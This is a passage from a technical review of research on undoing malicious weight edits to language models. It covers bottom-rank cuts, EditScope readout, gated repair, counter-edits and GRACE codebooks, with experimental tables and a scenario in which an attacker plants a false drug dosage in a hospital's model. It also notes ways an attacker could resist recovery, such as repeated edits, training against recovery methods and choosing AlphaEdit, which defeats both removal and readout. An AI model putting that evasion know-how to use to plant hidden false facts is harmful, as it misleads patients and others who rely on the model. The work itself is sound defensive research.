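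If an ordinary text token had the same effect, users could protect themselves by typing it at the start of their question. Youssef and colleagues searched for such tokens. Their best runs reached 79% on GPT-2 XL and 73% on GPT-J, the older models, but no run exceeded 1% on LLaMA 3.1. The only single token that worked was the special marker that separates texts in training, which an online service may not let users enter.

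Even with the weights intact, the best learned tokens failed to recover at least 14% of the original answers, so a failed recovery is weak evidence that an edit erased the answer. Baser and colleagues recovered 80% of the original answers after edits to the weights, which is close to what reversal tokens achieve when nothing has been erased. This suggests that few of the answers in their test were gone, but the comparison is rough because the methods and models differ.

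### Rare facts and heavier edits

Patil et al. and Xie et al. tested only facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. For GPT-J, that was 34% of the CounterFact questions with one-token answers. The training data probably repeated these facts many times, and several layers may contribute to each answer. A hospital's model might have learned an unusual drug dosage from only a few documents. If that answer depends mostly on the matrix that the attacker edits, much less of it may survive. None of these experiments compared common facts with rare ones.

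Most of the edits were also fairly mild. Baser and colleagues changed many facts in the same model, but four of their five editing methods write each new answer without trying to remove the old one. The fifth, CoME, also tries to unlearn the old answer, and the learned vectors still recovered between 77% and 84% of the original answers. That is encouraging, but CoME is not designed to defeat recovery. An attacker could edit the same fact repeatedly, cover many rewordings of the question, or add the step that hides the answer from the logit lens. An attacker with enough computing power could even train the model against known recovery methods. Survival rates from standard edits can't be used to predict how much of the original answer would remain after such attacks.

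## Removing an edit using only the edited weights

In the bottom-rank approximation of Youssef and colleagues, the defender drops the k largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix and keeps the rest. This takes no training or data and, unlike the masks that Holmov and colleagues trained, does not depend on the original model's outputs. Youssef and colleagues first posted the method in May 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

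The method relies on a guess that the edit dominates the largest pieces of the matrix. This may be true, because an editor has to add a strong signal to the matrix to make a model give a new answer with near certainty.

### Three small examples

Whether the cut works depends on how large the edit is and where in the matrix it falls. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) splits any update into terms, each linking one of the original matrix's input directions to one of its output directions, which is a convenient way to describe where an edit falls. The original matrix is diagonal in coordinates that follow those directions, so a small diagonal matrix is a reasonable stand-in for a real one.

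For example, the four-by-four diagonal matrix W = diag(3, 2, 1, 0) is the sum of three rank-one pieces, of sizes 3, 2 and 1, and maps the fourth direction to zero.

An edit that adds 10 at row 4, column 4 gives the matrix diag(3, 2, 1, 10). Its largest piece has size 10 and consists of the edit alone, so removing that piece leaves diag(3, 2, 1, 0), which is exactly W.

If an edit puts a 10 at row 4, column 1, the first column holds the original 3 at the top and the new 10 at the bottom. One piece covers the whole column, and its size is √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4. Dropping that piece removes both the 10 and the original 3, leaving diag(0, 2, 1, 0). For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the original matrix returns (3, 0, 0, 0), the edited one returns (3, 0, 0, 10), and the repaired one returns all zeros.

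Suppose the edit is 0.5 at row 4, column 3. The third column then holds 1 and 0.5, so its piece has size √1.25, or about 1.12, and ranks third. With k = 1, the defender removes the 3 and leaves the edit untouched. With k = 2, the defender also removes the 2. Only k = 3 removes the edit, and it also reduces the whole matrix to zero.

A weak edit is no easier to remove if it doesn't overlap with existing knowledge. If the 0.5 were at row 4, column 4, it would be a separate piece, but it would rank last.

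A real edit affects many of the matrix's directions at once, so it will usually combine these cases. Experiments are needed to determine which case dominates.

### How closely edits match the largest pieces

Youssef and colleagues had the update matrix D in their experiments, so they could compare it with the pieces of the edited matrix. After a ROME edit, all the rows of D are parallel. For each piece, they took the highest cosine similarity between one of its rows and a row of D, where 1 means the same direction, and averaged it over edits from ten relations.

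| Piece, by size | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

On GPT-2 XL, the largest piece points in almost exactly the same direction as the edit. On GPT-J, the edit seems to fall mainly on the first two pieces. On Llama 3, no piece clearly matches the edit, and the values vary so much (a standard deviation of 0.35 around the mean of 0.37) that the edit probably falls on different pieces for different facts. Qwen2.5 resembles GPT-J, with lower values.

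The similarity test compares rows and ignores columns, so the largest piece can score high even if it also contains original knowledge. In the second small example, the similarity is 1 because the edit and the largest piece both have all their weight in the first column, yet that piece also contains the original 3. The 0.98 therefore suggests that dropping the largest piece will remove the edit from GPT-2 XL, but it can't show how much original knowledge will be lost with it.

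### Results for single ROME edits

The main experiment used 310 facts from CounterFact, spread evenly over 31 relations. The researchers edited each fact separately with ROME, dropped between 0 and 15 pieces, and compared the resulting next token with those the original and edited models had produced.

| Model | Reversal accuracy, k = 1 | Best reversal accuracy | Editing accuracy at that k | KL divergence before the cut | KL divergence, k = 15 |
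|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.53 |

The first column of results fits the similarity test. Removing the largest piece is nearly enough to undo the edit on GPT-2 XL, but on Llama 3 the edit remains in almost every case. Results on Llama 3 were best at k = 15, the largest value tried, so a higher k might have recovered a little more.

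The results also hold for a variant of ROME and a second set of facts. With the variant, r-ROME, which uses one key consistently, the best figures were within 1.3 points of those in the table. The second set of facts came from the knowledge base YAGO and included relations such as which river another river flows into. The best figures there were 97% for GPT-2 XL, 84% for GPT-J and 73% for Llama 3.

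For GPT-2 XL, this is better than the trained mask's result. On unseen ROME edits, the top prediction with Holmov and colleagues' mask matched the original model's 77% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 66% on Qwen2.5. The two papers use different facts, so small gaps mean little, but the lack of access to the original model does not seem to make the cut much less accurate.

The method is better at removing false answers than at restoring the original ones. On GPT-J, the false answer remained in about 2% of cases and the original returned in 80%. In the remaining cases, nearly a fifth, the model gave a third answer. For example, Llama 3 originally gave Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canada, the edit changed this to Belgium, and the repaired model answered the United States. This can happen when the piece being removed holds both the edit and original knowledge, as in the second small example.

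Qwen2.5 has a different problem, in that a quarter of the edits still worked after 13 pieces were removed. The KL divergence at that point has a standard deviation of about 3.2, twice its mean, which suggests that the removal almost completely restored the original output on many prompts and hardly helped on others.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Removing large pieces of a weight matrix could harm the model in ways that don't show up on the edited prompts, since those pieces presumably do something useful. Youssef and colleagues tested Llama 3 at k = 15 on six tasks: judging grammar, recognising paraphrases, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The repaired models scored about the same as the edited ones, and their scores varied less from one edit to the next.

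This is reassuring about small cuts, but it compares the cut model with the edited model, not the original. The cut added no noticeable damage, though any damage from the edit itself could remain. A single ROME edit usually does little general harm, so the distinction may not matter much for Llama 3 at k = 15, where the cut removes 15 of 4,096 pieces. The researchers did not report the same check for other models or for the much larger cuts that some other editing methods require.

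### Edits made with MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one matrix. In these experiments, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each changed five, and MEND changed six. Youssef and colleagues dropped the k largest pieces from all the edited matrices at once.

Results changed most abruptly for MEND. Dropping one piece from each matrix restored the original next token in 74% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 71% on GPT-J, and left under 1% of the false answers. Dropping a second piece cut reversal accuracy to 56% on GPT-2 XL and 11% on GPT-J. Accuracy rose again at larger k but never returned to its first peak within the range tested. The edit sits almost entirely in the largest piece, and the model evidently needs the pieces after it.

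For the other two methods, the table below gives the best reversal accuracy and the k that produced it. The last two columns cover 1,000 facts, edited either all at once or in ten successive batches of 100. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that combination.

| Editing method and model | One edit | 1,000 at once | Ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (k = 750) |
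| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (k = 105) | 59% (k = 125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (k = 54) | 67% (k = 490) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% (k = 33) | 47% (k = 1,065) | 49% (k = 565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (k = 475) | 81% (k = 550) | 81% (k = 465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (k = 2,162) | 63% (k = 1,065) | 62% (k = 1,165) |

How large these values of k are depends on the number of pieces in a matrix, which is at most the length of its shorter side. That side is 1,600 for GPT-2 XL, 3,584 for Qwen2.5 and 4,096 for the other models. Removing one MEMIT edit from Mistral means removing about 1% of the pieces. Removing one AlphaEdit edit means removing the largest 30% of the pieces from each of five matrices in GPT-2 XL, and the largest 53% from each of five in Llama 3.

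The researchers attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the edit less pronounced, as in the third small example, where the defender has to remove sound knowledge to remove a weak edit. Surprisingly, Llama 3 still produced the original next token in 64% of cases with over half the pieces removed. Presumably the unedited layers carry much of the answer, which fits the evidence that original answers survive elsewhere in the model. But the 64% covers only the edited prompts, so everything else the model is supposed to do would need testing before it went back into service.

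MEMIT edits were harder to remove when made in bulk. A batch of 1,000 facts can add up to 1,000 rank-one pieces to each layer, which would explain why the best k on Qwen2.5 rose from 33 to 1,065. For comparison, Holmov and colleagues' mask matched the original top prediction for 60% of the facts in such a batch on the same model, but it was trained on the original model's outputs.

AlphaEdit's figures barely changed. The best k for Llama 3 even fell by half when the number of edits rose from one to 1,000, which would be odd if k reflected how much there was to remove. More likely, accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of k, so which k scores highest is largely chance.

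### An independent rerun with fixed cuts

Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of cut to roughly approximate the unedited model, which their own method required. They put 100 edits into each model, then dropped the 256 largest pieces for GPT-2 XL and the 512 largest for the other models, regardless of editing method. They tested on reworded versions of the edited prompts. The table shows how often the edited model's next token matched the original model's on CounterFact, before and after the cut.

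| Editing method | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21% → 95% | 31% → 84% | 28% → 79% |
| MEMIT | 47% → 83% | 24% → 63% | 21% → 61% |
| AlphaEdit | 33% → 83% | 33% → 55% | 26% → 51% |

The starting figures are well above zero because an edit doesn't always carry over to a reworded prompt. Where it doesn't, the model needs no repair, so the gain from the cut is smaller than the final figure. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the figure rose from 26% to 51%, still far from full restoration.

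On zsRE, the cut did better with Mistral, at 97% or 98% for all three methods, and gave 79%, 57% and 44% on Llama 3. Some of the high scores may be easy to reach because the zsRE prompts are complete questions, and a model that opens many replies with the same stock phrase will match itself on the first token whether or not it knows the answer.

Still, the rerun is useful evidence because it comes from a different group, covers many edits in one model, and uses the same cut for every editing method. It also shows that the cut removes wanted edits along with harmful ones, which is why Jiang and colleagues use it only as a step towards removing selected edits.

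### Does the defender really need no information?

Youssef and colleagues describe their method as working "without access to any information about the edit". This is true of the calculation, which turns a matrix and a number into another matrix, but someone has to choose those two inputs.

#### Which matrices to cut

In the experiments, the researchers knew which matrices they had edited and cut only those. They offer two ways for a defender to find the edited matrices.

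The first test measures how similar the rows of a matrix are to each other. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update point the same way, so adding the update shifts the matrix's rows in a common direction. The average cosine similarity between rows of GPT-2 XL's matrix was about 0.0001 before editing and between 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. A defender could compute this average for every layer and look for one where it is unusually high. On Llama 3, the rows of the update split about evenly between two opposite directions, so their effects cancel and the test doesn't detect the edit.

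The second test also works on Llama 3, though it separates edited from clean matrices less clearly than on GPT-J. The defender removes the k largest pieces of a matrix, for each k from 0 to 15, and each time has the model continue the same 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens. The defender then counts the different continuations of each passage. Removing the largest pieces should change the output more if the matrix was edited. On GPT-J, the average was 2.46 different continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with a clean one. On Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. The paper reports no error rate, so it is hard to say how often the test would identify the edited layer in a model with dozens of layers.

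Cutting from the wrong layer need not do much damage. When the researchers cut up to 15 pieces from a clean matrix, the model produced an average of 1.37 distinct continuations per passage. Every passage has at least one, so at most 37% of the passages changed at any point. A defender who suspects several layers could perhaps make shallow cuts in all of them without much harm, but the deep cuts that AlphaEdit requires would be riskier.

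#### How many pieces to drop

The researchers found the best k by comparing the repaired model with the original, and they reported accuracy on the same facts they had used to find it. A defender without the original model can't choose k or measure accuracy this way.

The choice of k hardly matters for ROME. Using k = 15 on all four models would put reversal accuracy at most 1.3 points below the best figure. The choice matters more when the defender does not know which editing method the attacker used. With k = 15, reversal recovers 43% of single MEMIT edits on Mistral, compared with 75% at the best k, and 55% of MEND edits on GPT-J, compared with 71%. It would probably achieve little against AlphaEdit, where the best results needed hundreds or thousands of pieces.

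A large fixed cut, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' rerun, avoids part of this problem, and it worked well on GPT-2 XL against all the methods tried. But it removes 12% to 16% of the pieces in each treated matrix, and the defender doesn't know whether removing 15 pieces would have been enough.

A defender who knows the false answer can raise k step by step, ask the question each time, and stop when the false answer disappears. The edit is then gone, but the original answer may not have come back. This method also requires knowledge of the edit, so it doesn't rely on the edited weights alone. A defender who also knows the original answer could make a counter-edit instead.

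The method requires a good guess about which editing method the attacker used and which layers it changed, but no knowledge of the edited fact. That guess is fairly easy if the attacker used a published tool with its default settings.

### What next-token scoring counts as a success

As the Tim Tebow example showed, next-token scoring can count a changed answer as a success. It also counts some outputs that state no fact. Among the sample outputs that Youssef and colleagues print, the original and the repaired GPT-2 XL both continued "Linate Airport was called after" with "the plane was reported missing", and the original and the repaired GPT-J both completed "The director of Darkman is" with "a man who has been". The cut restored the original behavior in both cases, but this is poor evidence that it brings back lost knowledge, because the original models showed none on those prompts.

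The score can also understate how well the repair worked. For David Beckham's profession, the original GPT-2 XL output "soccer player" and the repaired model output "footballer", which counts as a failure even though the two mean the same thing.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the first token determines what follows. They forced unrepaired edited models to begin with the original model's first token, then compared the next few tokens with the original's. Between 37% and 57% of these matched on the models they tested, although the edited models had almost never chosen the right first token on their own. They conclude that getting the first token right may be enough. In their results, it did make the rest of the sentence more like the original, but around half of the later tokens still differed, so a defender who cares about a date or a dosage would need to check the whole answer.

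### Reading the false answer from the weights

A defender who does not know the false answer may be able to extract it. Youssef and colleagues call their method for this *EditScope*. It treats the edited matrix as the input to be read and trains the rest of the model to read it:

1. The researchers make hundreds of edits with known answers and save each edited matrix.
2. They put one of these matrices into the model and feed the model five invented tokens, which are always the same and carry no meaning.
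3. They train one layer so that the model outputs the edited answer belonging to that matrix. The edited matrix itself stays fixed.
4. They repeat this over all the saved matrices, then insert one that the model has not met before and see what it outputs.

Since the five tokens never change, the only thing that can tell the model which answer to give is the matrix.

With 600 training matrices from ROME edits, EditScope identified the false answer for 99% of new edits on GPT-2 XL, 98% on GPT-J, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. On relations absent from the training data, it still identified between 87% and nearly 100%. It worked when the trained layer was the edited layer or an earlier one, and got worse the further the trained layer came after the edited one. The researchers think it succeeds because these editing methods give the new answer such an excessive probability that almost any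 input will produce it once the model has been trained for the task.

That also explains the failures. EditScope read over 99% of MEND edits, and 91% of MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5 but only 66% on Mistral. It read just 1.9% of AlphaEdit edits on GPT-2 XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. The researchers say AlphaEdit pushes the new answer less strongly, which leaves little excess signal to read. Spreading the edit over several layers can't be the whole reason, because MEMIT does that too. The weak signal also makes AlphaEdit's edits hard to remove, so an attacker who uses AlphaEdit is protected from both methods.

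EditScope finds the false answer but not the question. To help find the question, the researchers trained a simple classifier on compressed versions of the edited matrices to identify which of 30 relations had been edited. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 57% on GPT-J and 27% on Llama 3, compared with under 4% for guessing. If the two methods return "Rome" and "is located in", the defender can go through lists of places and ask the model where each one is.

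The researchers made the training edits for EditScope on the original weights. A defender without the original weights would have to make these edits on the suspect model, so every training matrix would already contain the malicious edit. Nobody seems to have tested whether EditScope still works in that case.

### The benchmark that calls weight edits hard to undo

In their May 2026 benchmark, EditRisk-Bench, Mao and colleagues are much more pessimistic about reversal. They write that weight edits are "difficult to revert without access to original model states" and describe reversal in general as either unstable or infeasible.

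Their experiments do not test this. They report reversal results only for in-context edits, not for edits to the weights. For the in-context edits, they followed earlier work by Youssef and colleagues on reversal tokens and found that recovery was partial and depended heavily on the prompting. They do not cite the bottom-rank paper, which had been public for a year.

"Difficult" is therefore a fairer description than "infeasible". The weight-editing methods in the benchmark include ROME and MEMIT, and cutting the largest pieces undid most single ROME edits on every model tried, without any copy of the original. But on Qwen2.5, this restored the original next token for fewer than two thirds of ROME edits and about half of MEMIT edits. With AlphaEdit, which the benchmark does not cover, the best result on Llama 3 required cutting more than half the pieces of five matrices.

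## Removing one harmful edit while keeping the useful ones

In the hospital example, the bottom-rank cut would probably remove most of the 99 useful corrections along with the one false dosage. Jiang and colleagues measured this loss on models with 100 edits. For ROME edits from CounterFact, the cut model's next token matched the edited model's on only 21% of the reworded prompts for GPT-2 XL, and on 31% for Mistral 7B and Llama 3. On GPT-2 XL, the edits had failed to change the answer to 21% of the reworded prompts even before the cut, so the cut seems to have kept almost nothing that the editor had added.

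A defender with a record of the 99 corrections could remove every edit and then reapply the corrections. A clinic that downloaded the hospital's model has no such record and doesn't know which of the model's answers are corrections. Jiang and colleagues designed a repair for this case. The defender needs the edited model, a list of suspect facts (each a subject and a relation) and a good idea of which layers the attacker edited. The aim is to restore the original answers for those facts and leave every other edit in place.

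### Where the list of suspects comes from

Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already supplied the list, and did not test what happens when the list is wrong. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes such a detector, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal vectors and output probabilities for a question to label the answer as edited or original. It needs little training data, and it also worked on facts from a different domain than its training examples. However, Mao and colleagues report that detectors need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to others. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues say that edits made by trained networks, as in MEND and related methods, remain hard to detect.

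The clinic needs to tell the harmful edit apart from the useful corrections, which are edits too. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to separate honest factual updates from misinformation, bias, offensive content and harmful instructions. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.745 over 92 trials. They warn that an error rate of about 25% is still a significant risk. If a classifier wrongly flagged a quarter of the hospital's 99 corrections, the clinic's list of suspected harmful edits would include about 25 useful ones and might still miss the false dosage.

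Those trials used three editing methods other than ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so the error rate could be different here. A false dosage also looks much like a corrected one, so the classifier can at best shorten the list, and a pharmacist with a drug reference would have to make the final decision.

### Changing part of a singular piece

Both the cut and the repair split the edited matrix into a dominant part, made of the largest rank-one pieces, and a residual part, which they leave unchanged. The cut removes the whole dominant part, while Jiang and colleagues' repair adjusts it entry by entry.

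Each piece has the form σuvᵀ, where σ is its size and u and v are vectors of length one. The method multiplies each entry of u and v by its own gate, a number between 0 (which removes the entry) and 1 (which leaves it unchanged).

Suppose one large piece of the edited matrix is [[7, 24], [0, 0]]. Its size is 25, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.28, 0.96). The false dosage has the key (1, 0) and a useful correction has the key (0, 1):

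- The piece contributes (7, 0) to the value for the false dosage and (24, 0) to the value for the correction.
- Dropping the piece removes both contributions.
- A gate of 0 on the first entry of v removes the 7 and keeps the 24.

In practice, the gates also shrink entries that should stay, because training starts every gate at 0.9. If the other gates in the example remain at 0.9, the 24 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 24, or about 19.4. After gating, the method therefore renormalises u and v, scaling them back to their original lengths. This turns v into (0, 1) and the correction's contribution into 25, which is much closer to 24. When Jiang and colleagues skipped this step in reversing 50 ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, the share of other edits preserved fell from 74% to 61%.

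A correction with the key (1, 1) would do worse, with its contribution falling from 31 to 25, because it depends partly on the entry that the gate removes. The method can work well only if different edits depend mostly on different entries. Jiang and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since earlier research found that an update still works when the editor keeps only the largest entries of its main singular vectors.

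Holmov and colleagues provide evidence that a harmful edit may be hard to remove on its own, because their single mask undid most edits it had not been trained on. After MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, removing 4.5% of the weights in just one of the edited layers made the model prefer the original answer for 74% of the new facts. Removing weights that many edits share would undo the useful edits along with the harmful one.

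### Training the gates

The defender sets the gates by gradient descent, minimizing

loss = λ_ref L_ref + λ_int L_int

where the two λs are weights that the defender chooses.

The original model isn't available as a target for the suspect facts, so Jiang and colleagues use the model with its dominant part removed as a coarse reference. The first term, L_ref, is the average KL divergence between the reference's next-token probabilities and the repaired model's over the suspect prompts. The reference has lost most of the useful corrections, but this does no harm because training uses its output only on the suspect prompts.

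The second term, L_int, limits side effects. ROME and related methods attach a fact to the last token of the subject, so a repair should mainly need to change the layer's output there. L_int is the average squared change that the gates make to the layer's output at all other tokens in the prompt.

The defender doesn't know what the useful edits are, so the loss has no term for them, and much of their protection comes from the L_int penalty. Removing the penalty reduced the share of other ROME edits that GPT-2 XL kept from 74% to 23%, almost as low as after the full cut. Evidently, a change that undoes nearly every edit at once, as Holmov and colleagues' mask does, is easy to find, and the penalty steers training away from it.

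The defender's prompts usually differ from the attacker's, which changes the subject's key slightly. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a small random vector to the key during training, so that the gates also work for nearby keys.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers, so the defender repairs one layer at a time, starting with the highest edited layer. The defender trains that layer's gates, writes the repaired matrix into the model and moves down to the next edited layer. MEMIT itself works upwards. Working downwards means that each layer still receives the edited model's keys while the defender trains that layer's gates. But repairing the lower layers later changes those keys, which may be one reason the method does worse on these edits.

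The weights in the loss are hard to choose in practice. Jiang and colleagues set λ_int 100 times higher for zsRE than for CounterFact. The clinic couldn't easily tell which value suits its own model, because it would need to know how well the useful edits were being preserved.

### Reversing one edit or fifty

Jiang and colleagues compared gating with a counter-edit that has the same coarse target. They used AlphaEdit to write the reference model's next-token probabilities back into the edited model, so the defender doesn't need to look up the original answer.

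The first table shows the results of reversing one of the 100 edits, across 100 runs. Each cell gives the share of matching next tokens, with the KL divergence in brackets. Predictions for the reversed edit are compared with the original model's, and predictions for the other edits with the edited model's.

| Dataset, editing method and model | Other edits kept, gating | Other edits kept, counter-edit | Edit reversed, gating | Edit reversed, counter-edit |
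|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME, GPT-J | 93% (0.03) | 99% (<0.01) | 81% (0.15) | 77% (0.22) |
| CounterFact, ROME, Llama 2 | 93% (0.03) | 98% (<0.01) | 86% (0.16) | 89% (0.18) |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, GPT-J | 60% (0.88) | 99% (<0.01) | 40% (1.47) | 40% (1.38) |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, Llama 2 | 82% (0.21) | 98% (<0.01) | 61% (0.57) | 52% (0.73) |
| zsRE, ROME, GPT-J | 92% (0.18) | 100% (0.01) | 98% (0.34) | 100% (0.22) |
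| zsRE, ROME, Llama 2 | 92% (0.05) | 98% (0.02) | 99% (0.17) | 100% (0.09) |
| zsRE, MEMIT, GPT-J | 83% (0.36) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.60) | 100% (0.38) |
| zsRE, MEMIT, Llama 2 | 93% (0.07) | 96% (0.02) | 99% (0.15) | 99% (0.15) |

The clinic would probably do better with the counter-edit if it had only one false dosage to remove. The counter-edit kept more of the other edits than gating did in every row and, with one exception, reversed the chosen edit about as often. After ROME edits from CounterFact on GPT-J, gating changed about 7 of the other 99 answers, while the counter-edit changed fewer than one on average. After MEMIT edits, gating changed about 39.

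The second table shows the results of reversing 50 of the 100 edits together.

| Dataset, editing method and model | Other edits kept, gating | Other edits kept, counter-edit | Edits reversed, gating | Edits reversed, counter-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME, GPT-2 XL | 74% (0.50) | 85% (0.11) | 96% (0.02) | 85% (0.13) |
| CounterFact, ROME, Mistral 7B | 90% (0.07) | 94% (0.02) | 84% (0.10) | 81% (0.13) |
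| CounterFact, ROME, Llama 3 8B | 84% (0.24) | 91% (0.05) | 76% (0.34) | 76% (0.28) |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 84% (0.18) | 90% (0.02) | 82% (0.14) | 79% (0.17) |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 55% (1.63) | 77% (0.38) | 59% (0.62) | 59% (0.72) |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 57% (1.10) | 79% (0.30) | 50% (0.99) | 51% (1.00) |
| zsRE, ROME, GPT-2 XL | 77% (0.22) | 47% (1.30) | 97% (0.39) | 99% (0.19) |
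| zsRE, ROME, Mistral 7B | 93% (0.10) | 77% (0.54) | 95% (0.25) | 97% (0.10) |
| zsRE, ROME, Llama 3 8B | 87% (0.44) | 86% (0.75) | 73% (0.49) | 61% (0.30) |
| zsRE, MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 85% (0.33) | 56% (1.29) | 97% (0.39) | 98% (0.21) |
| zsRE, MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 49% (2.67) | 47% (2.38) | 47% (0.78) | 38% (0.65) |

On CounterFact, the counter-edit again did less damage than gating to the other edits. Measured by KL divergence, this was true for every combination of five models and four editing methods. The choice is less clear for ROME on GPT-2 XL, where the counter-edit kept 85% of the other edits and gating kept 74%, but gating reversed more of the edits chosen for removal.

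On zsRE, gating usually kept more of the useful edits than the counter-edit did. Jiang and colleagues point to repeated subjects as one cause. A counter-edit changes the value stored for a subject's key, so it can disturb a useful edit about the same subject. This happens more often when the defender reverses many facts. GPT-J was an exception. It kept 69% of the useful edits with gating and 79% with the counter-edit after MEMIT edits, and 56% and 80% after AlphaEdit edits.

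Small differences in the second table mean little, since each figure averages only two runs. For counter-edits on zsRE, the standard deviation across runs reached almost 30 points.

AlphaEdit usually worked better for counter-edits than the attacker's own method. When Llama 3 had been given CounterFact edits with MEMIT, counter-edits with MEMIT reversed 10% of the chosen edits, compared with 59% for AlphaEdit. After ROME edits from zsRE on the same model, counter-edits with ROME kept 25% of the other edits, compared with 86% for AlphaEdit. A defender therefore doesn't need to identify the attacker's method to make a good counter-edit, although the experimenters did apply the counter-edits to the same layers the attacker had edited.

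### Asking the question in the attacker's words

One matrix in GPT-2 XL has about two million gates, and in these tests the defender trains them on only 1 to 50 prompts. With so many gates and so few prompts, training might correct the answers only for those wordings and leave the edit otherwise intact. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by training on reworded prompts and testing on the exact prompts used to make the edits. The table shows how often the repaired model's next token matched the original model's after they reversed 50 ROME edits.

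| Model | CounterFact, reworded | CounterFact, attacker's wording | zsRE, reworded | zsRE, attacker's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 59% | 97% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 46% | 73% | 56% |

Before the repair, answers to the attacker's wording matched the original model's between 0% and 20% of the time, so the gates do more than fit the training prompts. On CounterFact, roughly half of the original answers did not come back, so Jiang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the method reverses the edited fact itself. They compared answers only with the original model's, so we can't tell how many of the failures still gave the false answer and how many gave a third one.

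In this test, 89% to 100% of the other edits' answers stayed the same. Gating both sides of each piece was also important. On Mistral, gating v alone reversed 74% of the CounterFact edits on reworded prompts but only 18% on the attacker's wording.

The clinic doesn't know how the attacker phrased the false dosage, so after the repair it should test the model with many phrasings, including the short, plain statements that editing tools normally use.

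### How far the coarse target limits the repair

Gating rarely restored more original answers than the cut model it was trained to imitate. The clearest case is GPT-J after MEMIT edits from CounterFact. Before any repair, the edited model gave the original model's next token on 35% of the reworded prompts. The cut raised this to 40%, and gating 50 facts also reached 40%. The counter-edit, which had the same target, reached 41%. Changing the weights more precisely could not have helped much here, because the target was mostly wrong.

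Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A better target might raise it. The loss uses only next-token probabilities for the suspect prompts, so if the hospital had saved the original model's probabilities for those prompts, the clinic could use them in place of the cut model's. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Selective removal faced obstacles besides the target once a model held 1,000 edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact on Llama 3, the cut restored 63% of the original answers, but gating 50 of the facts restored only 30% of their original answers and kept 28% of the other edits. The counter-edit kept all the other edits but reversed none of the chosen ones. On zsRE, the cut restored 51% of the original answers, gating restored 2%, and the counter-edit again restored none. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the edits overlap more as they accumulate.

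Results on GPT-2 XL were much better. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, gating reversed 80% of the 50 chosen facts and kept 76% of the other 950, while the counter-edit reversed 79% and kept 89%. Prompts in the attacker's wording were still harder. Gating restored only 68% of the original answers on them, compared with 84% for the cut, so the gates had not fully reproduced their target.

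### Storing edits so that they can be deleted

The clinic's problem arises because all the edits are mixed together in the same matrices. An operator who expects to make mistakes can store each edit separately from the start. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, introduced a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a list of edits, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry has three parts:

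- The key is the vector that reached the layer when the operator made the edit.
- The value is a vector trained to make the model give the new answer.
- The radius sets how close another input's vector must be to the key for the edit to apply.

When a question arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the question falls within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer computes its output from the original weights. The search made one small model 1.32 times slower on average.

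Deleting an entry should therefore make the model answer the question with its original weights again. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that edits can "easily be undone", but they don't report testing deletion. Their rules for adding edits suggest that deleting an entry sometimes doesn't cleanly undo an edit.

If a new edit is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius instead of adding an entry. In one experiment, it stored 1,000 edits under 137 keys. Suppose the hospital correctly sets one drug's dose to 50 mg, and an intruder falsely sets a similar drug's dose to 50 mg. The two edits may share an entry, so deleting it to remove the false dose would also remove the correct one.

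If the answers differ, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. For example, suppose an honest key is at position 0 on a line, with a radius of 3. If an attacker adds an edit at position 2, both radii become 1. A rewording of the honest question at position −1.5 then no longer triggers the correction. Deleting the malicious entry doesn't restore the honest radius, so to undo the edit exactly, the operator needs a log of radius changes or a copy of the codebook from before the edit.

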